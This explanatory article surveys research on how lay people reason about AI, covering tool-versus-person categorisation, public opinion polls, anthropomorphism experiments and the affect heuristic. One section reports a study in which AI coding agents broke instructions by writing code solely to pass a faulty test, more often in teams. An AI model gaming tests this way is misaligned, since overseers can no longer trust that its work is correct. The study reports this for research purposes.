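# How lay people reason about the benefits and risks of AI: intuitive biases in folk AI ethics

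## What folk AI ethics is and how it is studied

Folk AI ethics is the everyday moral reasoning that people with no technical training in artificial intelligence (AI) apply to the technology, its uses and its dangers. These people make up most voters and customers. Psychologists want to know how they form their opinions, and in particular whether they rely on mental shortcuts that work well enough for tools, animals and other people but badly for AI.

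Suppose a woman reads that her local hospital now uses an AI program to look for tumours in X-ray images. She likes the idea because an early diagnosis might have saved her father. When a friend asks whether the program is safe, she says it surely is, though she has no idea how often it misses a tumour or reports one that is not there. She judges it safe because she likes what it is for. She may well be right, but she would have given the same answer about an unsafe program with the same purpose.

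Psychologists look for the folk theories behind judgements like hers, meaning the intuitive, untaught ways people explain and predict things. Folk psychology does this for minds (he is shouting because he is angry) and folk physics for objects (the cup will fall if you let go). Education adds to these theories without removing them. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments*, a paper on how people explain behaviour, cites experiments in which expert biologists under time pressure fell back on an intuitive biology in which plants are not alive. In another study it cites, physical scientists endorsed the idea that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Presumably an AI engineer can also reason like a lay person about AI, at least when she is in a hurry or outside her speciality.

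A bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard. One person's mistake about one program is not a bias unless it is part of a pattern that pushes many judgements the same way. *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) sets out the usual view among psychologists of judgement, which is that researchers must justify the standard independently of what people do, or else whatever people do will count as rational. Some standards concern coherence, meaning whether a person's judgements agree with each other. Someone who gives one candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and her rival a 70% chance has made an error whoever wins, because the chances add up to more than 100%. Other standards concern how well judgements match the world. For example, of all the events to which a forecaster gives an 80% chance, about 80% should happen.

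The standards for assessing a lay judgment about AI are mostly logic, expert opinion and what later happens, and the woman's verdict on the hospital program can meet one and fail another. Her reasoning is illogical because she drew a conclusion about errors from a premise about purpose. If the radiologists who tested the program also think it is safe, her verdict matches expert opinion, but she and the experts will both have been wrong if the program then misses a hundred tumours.

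Moral questions are harder still, because the standards conflict. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a research review, gives the example of "outcome bias", psychologists' term for letting the result of an act affect one's judgement of the person who did it. But a consequentialist, who holds that only consequences ultimately matter, would consider it an error to ignore the result. Anyone who judges an AI developer after an accident is therefore biased by one of these standards.

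### The review that named the subject

Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues (2021) gave the subject its name in *Socio-cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*, published in the journal *AI and Ethics*. The seven researchers worked at the University of Helsinki, in departments ranging from computer science to theology. They wanted to describe the debate about AI rather than add another position to it, and to describe the evolved habits of mind that, in their view, frame and hinder the debate among the general public.

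Laakasuo and colleagues argue that much of our intuitive thinking has not evolved to match the nature of AI. In their account, people sort what they encounter into categories such as tool, pet or predator, and each category brings its own automatic rules of inference. For example, people expect a tool to do its job and an agent to want something. They estimate that these capacities developed between about 2 million and 200,000 years ago, when nothing made of lifeless material behaved as if it were alive. AI looks like both an artefact and an agent, so people apply the rules of whichever category its appearance suggests, and those rules mislead them. Because citizens of a democracy have to debate AI, Laakasuo and colleagues regard this as a political problem as well as a psychological one. They recommend widespread education, starting in schools, that might in time give people a more suitable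 category.

Roughly half of the article is about this topic. The rest covers more general limits of moral thinking, such as favouritism towards one's own group and wishful thinking. The article ends with a count of "around 14" features of human cognition that make AI hard to discuss, with the caveat that the total depends on how one counts.

The exact number of biases is not very important. Laakasuo, Visala and Palomäki counted about 13 in an earlier Finnish version of the article, *Kuinka ihmismieli vääristää keskustelua tekoälyn riskeistä ja etiikasta* ("How the human mind distorts discussion of the risks and ethics of AI"); the English article has an extra section on wishful thinking just before its conclusion. Psychology also has no agreed list to compare the count against. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) note in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* that researchers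 have identified more than 200 biases, that some of these are the same bias under different names, and that there is still no scientific classification.

The 2021 article is a conceptual argument. It reports no original study and takes most of its evidence from other fields, such as developmental psychology for the way children tell agents from artefacts, and the cognitive science of religion for our readiness to see intentions behind events. This leaves a gap in many of its claims, because evidence that people in general see agents where there are none does not establish that they do so with AI, or that they do so strongly enough to change what they think of it. The article often acknowledges this gap with phrases like "it is plausible" and "can be hypothesized".

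Some of their evidence, such as people's reactions to a kicked robot dog or their preferences about self-driving cars, does concern machines. But the article came out in June 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT, and findings about robot dogs may not carry over to a chatbot that someone talks to every day. Four years later, in the same journal, Roy-Stang and Davies discussed a long list of biases and were still proposing studies to test whether those biases apply to AI as predicted.

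The evolutionary explanation is probably the hardest part to test, but little else depends on it. If liking a program makes people think it is safe, it does so whether they inherited that tendency or learned it from advertisements.

### Surveys, experiments and arguments

Much of the direct evidence about AI comes from rating surveys, in which people place their opinions on numbered or labelled scales. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025, using separate five-point scales to ask how risky and how beneficial AI would be. For society as a whole, 48.6% chose one of the top two points for risk and 25.5% did so for benefit. Only 24.1% rated the risk to themselves that high. Separate scales let a respondent rate AI as both very risky and very beneficial, which is impossible when the question asks which of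 the two is greater.

Surveys like this one can show how common an opinion is and which opinions go together. Researchers measure the second with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 when people who give high ratings on one scale also give high ratings on the other, close to −1 when high ratings on one go with low ratings on the other, and close to 0 when the two have no straight-line relation. Suppose five people rate the hospital program from 1 to 5. Their usefulness ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their risk ratings, in the same order, are 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1. The correlation is −0.9 because the risk ratings fall as the usefulness ratings rise, except between the second and third person.

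This correlation could have several causes. Perhaps thinking the program useful made these people less afraid of it, or being afraid made them see less use in it. A general liking for new technology could also have influenced both ratings. The meaning of such a correlation also depends on what the researchers compared. They may compare people, as here, or they may average everyone's ratings for each of many AI applications and compare the applications. In the second case, a strong negative correlation means that the applications people find more useful on average are also the ones they find less risky. Those judgments could be accurate, if the more useful applications really are safer. The correlation also doesn't show whether a person who finds a given program more useful than her neighbour does will also find it safer.

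A regression weight answers a slightly different question: how much does an overall opinion change with one rating when the other ratings stay the same? Imagine that the following formula best predicts people's overall opinion of the program, with every scale running from 1 to 5:

overall opinion = 2 + 0.6 × benefit − 0.3 × risk

Someone who rates the benefit at 4 and the risk at 2 has a predicted opinion of 3.8. If they rated the benefit at 5 instead, the prediction would be 4.4. The difference, 0.6, is the weight of benefit. One more point of risk lowers the prediction by 0.3, so benefit counts for twice as much in this invented case. The comparison is fair only if a point means about the same on both scales. It is also less reliable when benefit and risk ratings are strongly correlated, because there are then few cases in which one changes without the other. Like a correlation, a weight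 describes a pattern in the answers and cannot by itself show what caused what.

To find out whether one belief changes another, researchers run experiments in which they vary what people read. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett tested whether people infer from a machine's intelligence that it is moral. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in total, and preregistered each one, meaning that they fixed their plans in advance. In one text, they told participants that experts expect AI to become far more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and that it is already better than us at chess and mathematics. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who reads which text, so the groups resemble each other on average in age, politics and everything else. A difference in their later ratings that is too large to be luck therefore comes from the text.

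It is less certain which feature of the text affected readers' ratings. A passage praising AI's abilities may also make readers feel good about AI, and that feeling alone could raise their opinion of its morals. In addition, ratings collected a few minutes after someone reads a paragraph are weak evidence of what she will think next month.

Even a clean experimental result shows only that something influences people's judgments, and calling those judgments mistaken requires a further standard. Myers and Everett call the inference from intelligence to morality an apparent misconception, based on the orthogonality thesis from philosophy, which holds that an artificial agent can become more intelligent without becoming more moral. Conceptual argument can supply such standards and suggest mechanisms that nobody has yet thought of testing, but it cannot establish how many people make a mistake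 or how large the mistake is.

Laakasuo and colleagues argue that people cannot be expected to understand AI or its ethical problems accurately, because AI rests on conditional statements and probabilities, which people do not grasp without long training. These premises have decent support, but the step from them to the conclusion is weak. Patients form sensible opinions about medicines without knowing any chemistry, by asking what a drug did to other people who took it. People may be able to judge AI in a similar way, and only data on their actual judgements could settle the matter.

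### Current opinion

Lay opinion of AI is negative on balance and has become more so. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Australians who say AI's potential benefits outweigh its potential risks to society fell from 45% in 2024 to 34% in 2026. The share who say the risks outweigh the benefits rose from 52% to 64%. The institute, a think tank that polls Australians regularly, found the same trend across age groups, education levels and incomes.

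Americans gave similar answers in an October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. As ABC News reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% said that AI is bad for society and 42% that it is good. Respondents split almost evenly on whether AI is good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally.

The measured share of Americans who are positive about AI depends heavily on the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys from 2026. In the Ipsos poll, more than two fifths of respondents were positive. The Pew Research Center survey offered a middle answer, which 37% chose; 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. In Pew's surveys, the ratio of negative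 to positive answers has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one.

Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer because their results can be misleading. In one such poll, a fifth of US adults under 30 appeared to believe that the Holocaust never happened, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

The reason opinion has soured is less clear. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) covers a longer period and uses a question that makes people choose between two statements. Between 2020 and January 2026, the share who chose the statement about AI's potential to improve their lives fell from about 52% to 43%, while the share who chose the one about significant risks to their quality of life rose from about 33% to 49%. Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, concludes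 that people see more risk as they become better informed. That may be right, but the question measures opinion, not knowledge, and much else changed in those years.

All these figures are also averages over very different uses of AI. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and concerned that it may take jobs. They wanted to slow its development, but not to stop it.

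## Treating AI as a tool or as a person

People usually decide what kind of thing a machine is before they ask whether it is useful or dangerous. Laakasuo and colleagues begin with that decision, and most of the biases they tie specifically to AI follow from it.

People first categorize a thing by a few visible features, then infer its other properties from the category. A woman who sees something small and furry run under her shed concludes that it is an animal. She then assumes that it eats, can feel pain and may bite if cornered, though she has observed none of this. If she finds an odd metal object in a kitchen drawer, she classes it as a tool and wonders what it is for, but does not consider whether it eats or feels pain.

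In this account, one of the most important distinctions people make is between agents (humans and some animals) and everything else, and children make it very early. AI has features of both. A chatbot is a product that a company builds and sells, but it also answers questions and apologises for its mistakes. Some researchers in robotics and developmental psychology therefore speak of a "new ontological category", meaning a basic kind of thing that doesn't fit the categories people already have. Laakasuo and colleagues argue that because people lack a category for AI, they treat one robot as a toy and another as a child.

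Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, tested whether AI falls between the familiar categories. They asked 975 US adults to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee and an adult human. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of half of these and rated each one from 0 to 100 on its capacity to plan and control itself, its capacity to feel pain and pleasure, its moral responsibility for harm, and how wrong it would be to harm it.

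Participants rated the AI systems' planning and self-control from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. They gave a rock 4 and an adult human 94. No AI system scored above 17 on the capacity to feel, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. But participants gave a self-driving Tesla 55 for moral responsibility, about the same as a chimpanzee.

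AI seems to fall between the familiar categories, but it is less clear that people force it into one of them. They granted the car a good deal of responsibility and almost no feeling. If they had classed it as an animal or a person, they should have granted it both, and if they had classed it as a tool, they should have granted it neither. Perhaps people can describe a mixed thing accurately when asked about each quality separately in a questionnaire, but still react to it as a tool or a person when it is in front of them. In that case, the category theory describes quick reactions, and surveys of considered opinion test it only indirectly.

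### "They only do what they have been programmed to do"

People who think of AI as a tool often say that machines only do what they have been programmed to do. Laakasuo and colleagues agree that this is true, but call it a fallacy because people wrongly conclude from it that somebody must know in advance what the machine will do.

The conclusion is nearly right for an ordinary program. A programmer who builds a tax calculator writes a rule for each case, and the calculator follows those rules, apart from bugs. The developers of a learning system instead write a learning procedure and a measure of success. Nobody writes the system's behaviour itself, which depends on that procedure and on the environment the system learns in.

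The example in the 2021 review dates from 2013, when DeepMind trained a program to play several Atari video games. The program received only the pixels that a human player would see, and its goal was to raise the score. Over many rounds, it tried moves and kept what worked, until it outplayed the best humans at some of the games. It learned to do whatever a game rewarded, such as flying an aeroplane or killing characters, and it needed no instruction or desire to kill.

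That program could not read, so it could hardly have disobeyed its makers. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can read instructions and still break them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code whose only purpose was to pass the faulty test. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% broke the instructions in this way. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their members' work. In the first round, when the record was still empty and so there was nothing to copy, 33% cheated (133 of 408).

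Vaid found that the gap was explained by one sentence that appeared only in the instructions for teams. It stated that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received that sentence, while agents in teams cheated in only 4 of 68 cases when Vaid removed it. The sentence does not permit cheating, and a person reading the instructions beforehand would probably not have identified it as the dangerous one.

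Cheating also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even in the 84 cases where it could see that a teammate had got away with it. Because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, we can infer little from the percentages about how often agents cheat in other kinds of work. The results do show that agents can break an explicit rule without anyone telling them to.

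These agents did what they had been programmed to do, in the sense that their training must have left them inclined to write code that passes tests. But a defender of the slogan could say the same whatever the agents had done, so knowing that a system is programmed does not help anyone foresee what it will do.

People can foresee some of what a learning system will do by testing it. Vaid, for example, now knows roughly how often one kind of agent cheats on one kind of task, and which sentence makes the cheating worse. Laakasuo and colleagues recommend testing systems in varied environments, but warn that a new element can still disrupt a system that has passed. Image-recognition programs, for instance, have labelled pictures of dogs and buildings as ostriches after someone added noise invisible to the human eye.

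It is not known how common the mistake is. Laakasuo and colleagues describe the slogan as a common thought but give no figures for how many people believe it or how many of those then conclude that AI is predictable.

### Cold reason and good purposes

Laakasuo and colleagues also argue that people regard algorithms as coolly or even perfectly rational. Their main example is a United Airlines flight in 2017. The airline needed a seat, nobody would give one up for the $800 on offer, and a software algorithm picked a passenger to remove. Staff did not question the choice. The passenger refused to leave, and he suffered a concussion and lost a tooth when he was violently removed. The company's market value then fell by hundreds of millions of dollars. Offering another passenger several thousand dollars would have been far cheaper, but the algorithm's rules did not cover that option and the staff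 did not suggest it.

The case is weak evidence about AI, as Laakasuo and colleagues partly concede. They note that the staff may have obeyed because of an inflexible corporate hierarchy, and they leave it to further research to separate the hierarchy's influence from the algorithm's. If the airline's employees would have enforced a list from head office just as readily, they were not showing any special respect for algorithms. To test this, researchers would have to give employees of the same company the same list and vary only whether they think a manager or a program wrote it.

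Obedience alone cannot show whether the staff would have been treating the program as a tool or as a person. Laakasuo and colleagues describe the case as a kind of anthropomorphism, in which people treat a program as an authority with an unbiased mind. But people also defer to bathroom scales, and nobody thinks they see the scales as a person.

Research on the wider belief is mixed. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) cites a study in which participants trusted AI-generated medical advice more than advice written by doctors, whether or not it was correct. But Laakasuo and colleagues themselves cite research in which people considered machines unfit to make moral decisions. Both findings could be true if people trust algorithms more with facts than with moral choices. If so, the United staff should have been suspicious, because removing a paying passenger from a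 plane is at least partly a moral choice. That would make the hierarchy the likelier explanation.

Laakasuo and colleagues also connect our view of tools with egocentric teleology, the intuition that things exist for a purpose and that the purpose is to serve us. They cite experiments in which preschool children attributed purposes even to icebergs and rocks. By the same intuition, people assume that a complicated device that does something useful must have been made for that use. Since the use is a human one, they infer that the device is on our side and therefore unlikely to harm us. Laakasuo and colleagues think this is one reason people rarely see smartphones, cars or care robots as morally troubling.

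The first step is an error about icebergs but not about smartphones, which people designed for a purpose. Later steps can still go wrong, because the designer's purpose may have been to sell advertisements rather than to serve the user, and even a device with an excellent purpose can have terrible effects. The woman who trusted her hospital's tumour program because she liked its purpose mistakenly inferred good effects from a good purpose.

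Laakasuo and colleagues offer no direct evidence that people reason this way about AI. Most Americans in the Ipsos poll said AI is bad for society, which seems unlikely if they saw complex technology as good by default. The bias might still affect how people see the devices they use. Respondents to the same poll split almost evenly on whether AI is good or bad for them personally, which is compatible with people judging their own chatbot less harshly than the industry.

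### Seeing a mind in the machine

The opposite habit is to treat AI as a person. Laakasuo and colleagues explain it partly by agency detection, the readiness to infer that a being with intentions caused an event or movement. Researchers have also used agency detection to explain belief in gods and spirits. The usual explanation for this readiness is that failing to notice a real agent is much more dangerous than imagining one that isn't there.

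Suppose an early human hears a rustle in the grass. Lions cause 5 of every 100 rustles, and the wind causes the rest. Retreating always takes 1 unit of effort, while staying near a lion does harm equal to 200 units. Over 100 rustles, always retreating takes 100 units of effort, while never retreating does 5 × 200 = 1,000 units of harm. Always retreating is far better, even though 95 of the 100 retreats are unnecessary. In general, if the chance of a lion is p, staying does 200 × p units of harm on average, so retreating is better whenever p is greater than 1/200, or half a per cent.

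Whether the tendency to treat AI as a person counts as a bias depends on whether we judge it by its accuracy or by the harm it prevents. Someone who assumes every rustle is a lion is usually wrong, but she is doing well if her aim is to limit harm, because missing a real lion is much worse than a false alarm. With AI, nobody has settled how much harm each kind of mistake does. A man who falls in love with a program that feels nothing may waste years on it, while a society that ignores the feelings of programs that do have them may cause a great deal of suffering.

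A low threshold for detecting hidden beings, such as lions, also does not explain very well how people judge whether a chatbot has a mind. An early human had to guess from very little evidence whether anyone was there, while a chatbot's user has pages of fluent text and must judge whether the thing that produced it has a mind. Laakasuo and colleagues offer a second explanation that fits better. They suggest that people who see intelligent, goal-directed behaviour assume there is a conscious self behind it, because among humans there always has been.

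Their best-known evidence is how people react when robots are "abused". When somebody pushes or kicks one of the animal-like or humanlike robots made by the US company Boston Dynamics, many viewers call it bullying and feel sorry for the robot. Hardly anyone objects in the same way when a man bangs on his keyboard, throws his phone or kills characters in a computer game. Laakasuo and colleagues point out that the robots, devices and game characters all process information in similar ways, so the sympathy must come from how the robot looks and moves.

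But researchers who studied these reactions suggested that viewers are judging the kicker, whom they find callous, so they need not be mistaken about the robot. That judgement can be sound even if the robot feels nothing, because someone who enjoys kicking a thing that looks and moves like a dog may also be unkind to dogs. Laakasuo and colleagues partly agree. They see merit in teaching people to treat robots as if robots deserved moral concern, for the sake of people's own character, which would be an odd recommendation if the reaction were simply an error.

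People can also talk about a machine's mind without believing it has one. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) lists several positions that people may hold when they use the same words. An agnostic, for example, believes neither that the robot can have mental states nor that it cannot. The paper also discusses the view that people ascribe thoughts to robots as they do to cartoon characters, without taking those thoughts to be real. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls such talk "ironic" and contrasts it with literal talk, as when we say that a dog is anxious in a thunderstorm. Only literal talk expresses a belief that could be false, so it matters what people say when researchers ask them directly.

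### What people believe about AI experience

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults, chosen to represent the population, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Both groups estimated how likely it was that AI systems had subjective experience or would have it by a given date. Having subjective experience meant perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view. The table shows the median answers.

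| Probability that AI has subjective experience | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Never | 25% | 10% |

By these figures, most people did not think the AI of 2024 had a mind, and their estimates were close to the researchers'. A minority gave much higher estimates, which raised the averages for 2024 above the medians, to 16% among the public and 12% among the researchers.

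Other surveys seem to show far more belief in AI consciousness. Shevlin cites one in which about two thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a nonzero chance of having conscious experiences, and another, with more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which roughly a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. These results conflict less than they appear to. A person who answers "2%" counts among the two thirds but also lowers the median, and someone who once believed their chatbot was conscious may now give that a low probability. The wording of the question probably accounts for much of the difference, although the samples and dates also differed.

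The public and the researchers disagreed more sharply about which tasks require a mind. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to perform at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list for which most researchers thought this. The public's view is close to the inference from clever behaviour to a conscious self that Laakasuo and colleagues describe. As AI improves, someone who believes that only a being with feelings can do a therapist's job may find that a chatbot does it well. They would then have to give up the belief or conclude that the chatbot has feelings.

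The researchers' answers are an imperfect standard. Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part, although it gave the topic only as AI, so they probably didn't join because of an interest in consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues also caution that AI researchers may understand mental capacities differently from specialists in the science and philosophy of mind.

Those specialists disagree among themselves, and this affects the charge of anthropomorphism. If AI systems turned out to have experiences, the people who felt nothing for them would be the ones who were wrong. Laakasuo and colleagues openly assume that AI is not conscious, but add that there is no scientific or philosophical consensus on what consciousness is. Some philosophers, such as Daniel Dennett, hold that it is information processing, which a machine could in principle perform. Others, including the mathematician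 Roger Penrose, have proposed that computation on ordinary chips may be unable to produce it.

Shevlin leaves consciousness aside and examines a common argument against any kind of machine mind, that a chatbot is "just" an algorithm predicting the next word. He replies that the same system can have several correct descriptions at different levels. When a person feels that a room is too hot, one can describe what the sense of temperature is for, how the brain compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or which nerves carry the signals. The description of the nerves is complete in its own terms, but it does not show that the person has no mind, and a description of next-word prediction does not show that a chatbot has none. Shevlin recognises that this reply removes a bad argument against machine minds without supplying a good argument for them. He also gives a reason to distrust what chatbots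 say about themselves, which is that they learn from human writing, and human writing is full of talk about feelings. For example, one model that Anthropic had put in charge of a vending machine said that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer.

Shevlin more usefully suggests that some mental words apply under stricter conditions than others. Pain and nausea seem to depend on particular bodily mechanisms, and a chatbot is unlikely to have anything similar. Belief and desire may require less, and a program might have something like them to a limited degree. Folk psychology can predict an AI's behaviour better than treating the AI as a tool does, although Laakasuo and colleagues consider folk psychology a hindrance here. Someone who thought of Vaid's agents as wanting to pass the tests would have been less surprised by the cheating than someone who thought of them as following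 instructions. The first person would be wrong only if they also expected the agents to feel guilty.

### Does a human-like machine seem safer?

Designers often give chatbots names, faces and a friendly tone. If these features make a program seem more competent than it is, they may also make its advice seem safer than it is. Reani and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 1,256 participants, who asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. Each participant used one of eight versions, assigned at random. The versions differed in picture (a photo of a man or an image of a computer), name (David or a bot number) and style (chatty or mechanical). After the chatbot recommended an investment, participants rated on seven-point scales how human it seemed, how much they trusted its competence and its goodwill, and how risky it would be to follow the advice.

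The design features, which were the randomised part of the study, had small effects. A chatty style raised the rating of human-likeness by 0.29 points and the photo raised it by 0.20, while the name made practically no difference. No combination of features measurably changed people's trust in the financial program.

Reani and colleagues based their main conclusions on how participants' ratings went together. People who found the chatbot one point more human trusted its competence 0.218 points more. Each extra point of that trust, in turn, went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives the effect that runs through trust in competence:

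0.218 × (−0.320) = −0.07

But among people with equal trust in its competence, those who found the chatbot one point more human saw 0.154 points more risk. Adding the two gives the overall relation:

0.154 − 0.07 = 0.084

Participants who found the chatbot more human thought its advice slightly riskier overall, though human-likeness accounted for less than 1% of the variation in perceived risk. Reani and colleagues instead emphasise the effect through trust and warn that human-like design may make users feel safer than they are.

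Their warning fits better for participants who said they knew little about finance. In this group, the path through trust was −0.093 and the remaining link was 0.042, which was not distinguishable from zero, for a total of about −0.05. For participants who said they knew a lot, the figures were −0.060 and 0.161, for a total of about 0.10. Both totals leave out a small contribution from trust in the chatbot's goodwill. A human-like manner may therefore reassure novices a little and make knowledgeable people more wary. But because perceived humanness was not randomly assigned, people who like chatbots may simply have rated them higher on both humanness and competence. A lower rating of risk is also an error only if the investment was riskier than the participant thought, which the study did not measure.

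### When each mistake occurs

Treating an AI as a tool and treating it as a person lead to opposite mistakes. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints. The manager thinks of it as a tool, so she expects it to follow the script she wrote and rarely checks its messages. She overlooks what it can do without instructions, and is astonished when it promises a customer a refund that the shop does not offer. The customer thinks of it as a person. He takes its apology for regret and believes it will feel bound by its promise, though it probably has no conscience.

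If people can see AI as either a tool or a person, researchers can explain almost any reaction after the fact. They can attribute neglect of a danger to seeing a tool, and pity or fear to seeing a person. The theory is testable only if they specify beforehand which features of a machine cause which reaction. Laakasuo and colleagues do this in part, proposing that a machine's surface appearance and its intelligent, goal-directed behaviour make people see a mind in it. But most AI shows such behaviour, including the systems that people supposedly treat as tools.

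*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments in which 2,702 US adults read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. Some participants read that Corion was autonomous and that, when a cool breeze came in, it switched itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. Others read that it was sentient and that the breeze gave it intense pleasure. In two of the experiments, the text covered both qualities and described Corion as having both, one or neither.

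People inferred qualities that the text did not mention. Those who read only that Corion was autonomous rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those who read that it was not autonomous. Those who read only that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than those who read that it had none. The category theory requires this kind of inference. Some of the gap may come from the comparison texts, which made Corion sound like an appliance by denying it the quality in question. The inference was much weaker in later experiments that specified both qualities, so people seem to rely on the category mainly when they lack this information.

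Autonomy and sentience also produced different reactions, so "treating AI as a person" covers at least both fear of a machine that sets its own goals and concern for one that feels. Autonomy made AI in general seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first. Sentience did so in only one of the three experiments that varied it, but it did more than autonomy to make people see a mind in Corion and think that AI deserves moral concern.

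This may explain an apparent conflict with the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, in which 59% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that when people imagine a machine that feels, they also imagine one that acts independently. Neither the survey question nor the one experiment in which sentience increased perceived threat separated sentience from autonomy. When participants also read whether Corion was autonomous, sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful.

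None of this had much effect on what people wanted governments to do. Autonomy did not change support for banning advanced AI, while sentience raised it in one experiment, lowered it in another and left it unchanged in a third. Corion was also imaginary, and reading that a machine has feelings is different from talking to one that seems to have them.

The evidence on real products points to similar cues. Participants in the study by Ladak and colleagues rated the robot puppy highest among the AI systems for the capacity to feel, and the Diplomacy program highest for planning. In the survey of seventy countries, people seemed to believe a chatbot was conscious less because it expressed empathy than because it did things like gradually change its tone or ask an unprompted question.

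Companies choose many of these features, so which of the two mistakes is more common can change as products change. Shevlin recounts that until the late 2010s, the best-known AI systems were specialised programs that translated text or played games, which gave users little reason to see them as people. The chatbots that followed talk in the first person, and companion apps are often designed to weaken users' sense that they are only playing along.

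## Why useful things seem safe and risky things seem useless

Whether people like or dislike a machine can shape how dangerous and how useful they think it is. The woman who trusted her hospital's tumour program was using what psychologists call the affect heuristic ("affect" means feeling). People who use this rule of thumb judge how risky or useful something is by how good or bad it feels.

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) propose that people's mental images of things carry good and bad feelings, which people consult when they need a quick judgement. Suppose someone asks a man how risky nuclear power is. He could recall its accident record and compare it with that of coal, but that is hard work. Instead he pictures a cooling tower, gets a bad feeling and answers that nuclear power is very risky. When he is then asked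 how useful it is, he pictures the same tower, feels the same dislike and answers that it is not much use.

When people rate both risk and benefit from one feeling, they make inverse risk-benefit judgements, in which the more useful a thing seems to them, the less risky it seems, and vice versa. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, had already found that this pattern was robust and was linked to a person's overall opinion of the activity or technology. Their finding did not show whether the opinion produced the ratings or the reverse. Finucane and colleagues proposed that the feeling comes first and tested this in two experiments.

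### Risk and benefit in the world

Risk and benefit are different things. Roller blading is fun and can lead to a collision with a car, but you can't directly infer how risky it is from how fun it is. Finucane and colleagues argue that across all human activities, risk and benefit probably rise together. Very beneficial activities can be safe or dangerous, but an activity with little benefit is unlikely to be very dangerous, because society would have banned it.

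They offer this as a hypothesis, without data, but an invented example shows how it would work. Imagine nine new technologies, one for each combination of low, medium or high benefit and low, medium or high risk, with each level scored 1, 2 or 3. Across all nine, the correlation between risk and benefit is zero. Society then drops the three technologies whose risk is greater than their benefit. Of the six that remain, the only high-risk one has high benefit and the only low-benefit one has low risk. The correlation across these six is 0.5.

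This filter is slow and misses some products. Cigarettes are still on sale, although the students in the first experiment rated them above 6 out of 7 for risk and below 2 for benefit. New technologies have not yet been through the filter, so there is little reason to expect the riskier AI products of any given year to be more useful than the safer ones.

A negative correlation between people's ratings of risk and benefit can also be accurate, if the riskier things they rate really are less beneficial. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) asked about 600 young Swedish adults to rate 64 activities from 1 to 7. Some rated only the risks, some only the benefits and some both. The correlation between the average ratings was −0.86 when different people rated risks and benefits, and −0.85 when the same people rated both. So the pattern doesn't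 arise merely because people try to make their two answers consistent. But the list ranged from hard drugs and shoplifting to reading a book. A smaller group of students who rated nearly the same list gave cocaine 6.22 for risk and 1.59 for benefit, and drinking water 1.67 for risk and 6.04 for benefit. Those answers seem about right, and anyone who judged such a list well would produce a strong negative correlation.

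To show that a feeling distorts the ratings, researchers have to change something that should make no difference and see whether the ratings change anyway.

### Rating against the clock

In their first experiment, Finucane and colleagues varied how long people had to answer. They reasoned that people in a hurry cannot weigh evidence and so rely more on feeling, which should make the inverse pattern stronger. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits to Australian society of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and alcoholic drinks. The researchers randomly assigned 28 of them to answer under time pressure. These students saw a 5.2-second countdown for each item, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

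For each item, the researchers then calculated the correlation between how beneficial and how risky the students thought it was. The average correlation was −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without, meaning that students who saw more benefit in an item tended to see less risk, especially when hurried. The correlation was more strongly negative under pressure for 19 of the 23 items. It changed most for alcohol, from practically zero (0.07) among unhurried students to −0.71 among hurried ones.

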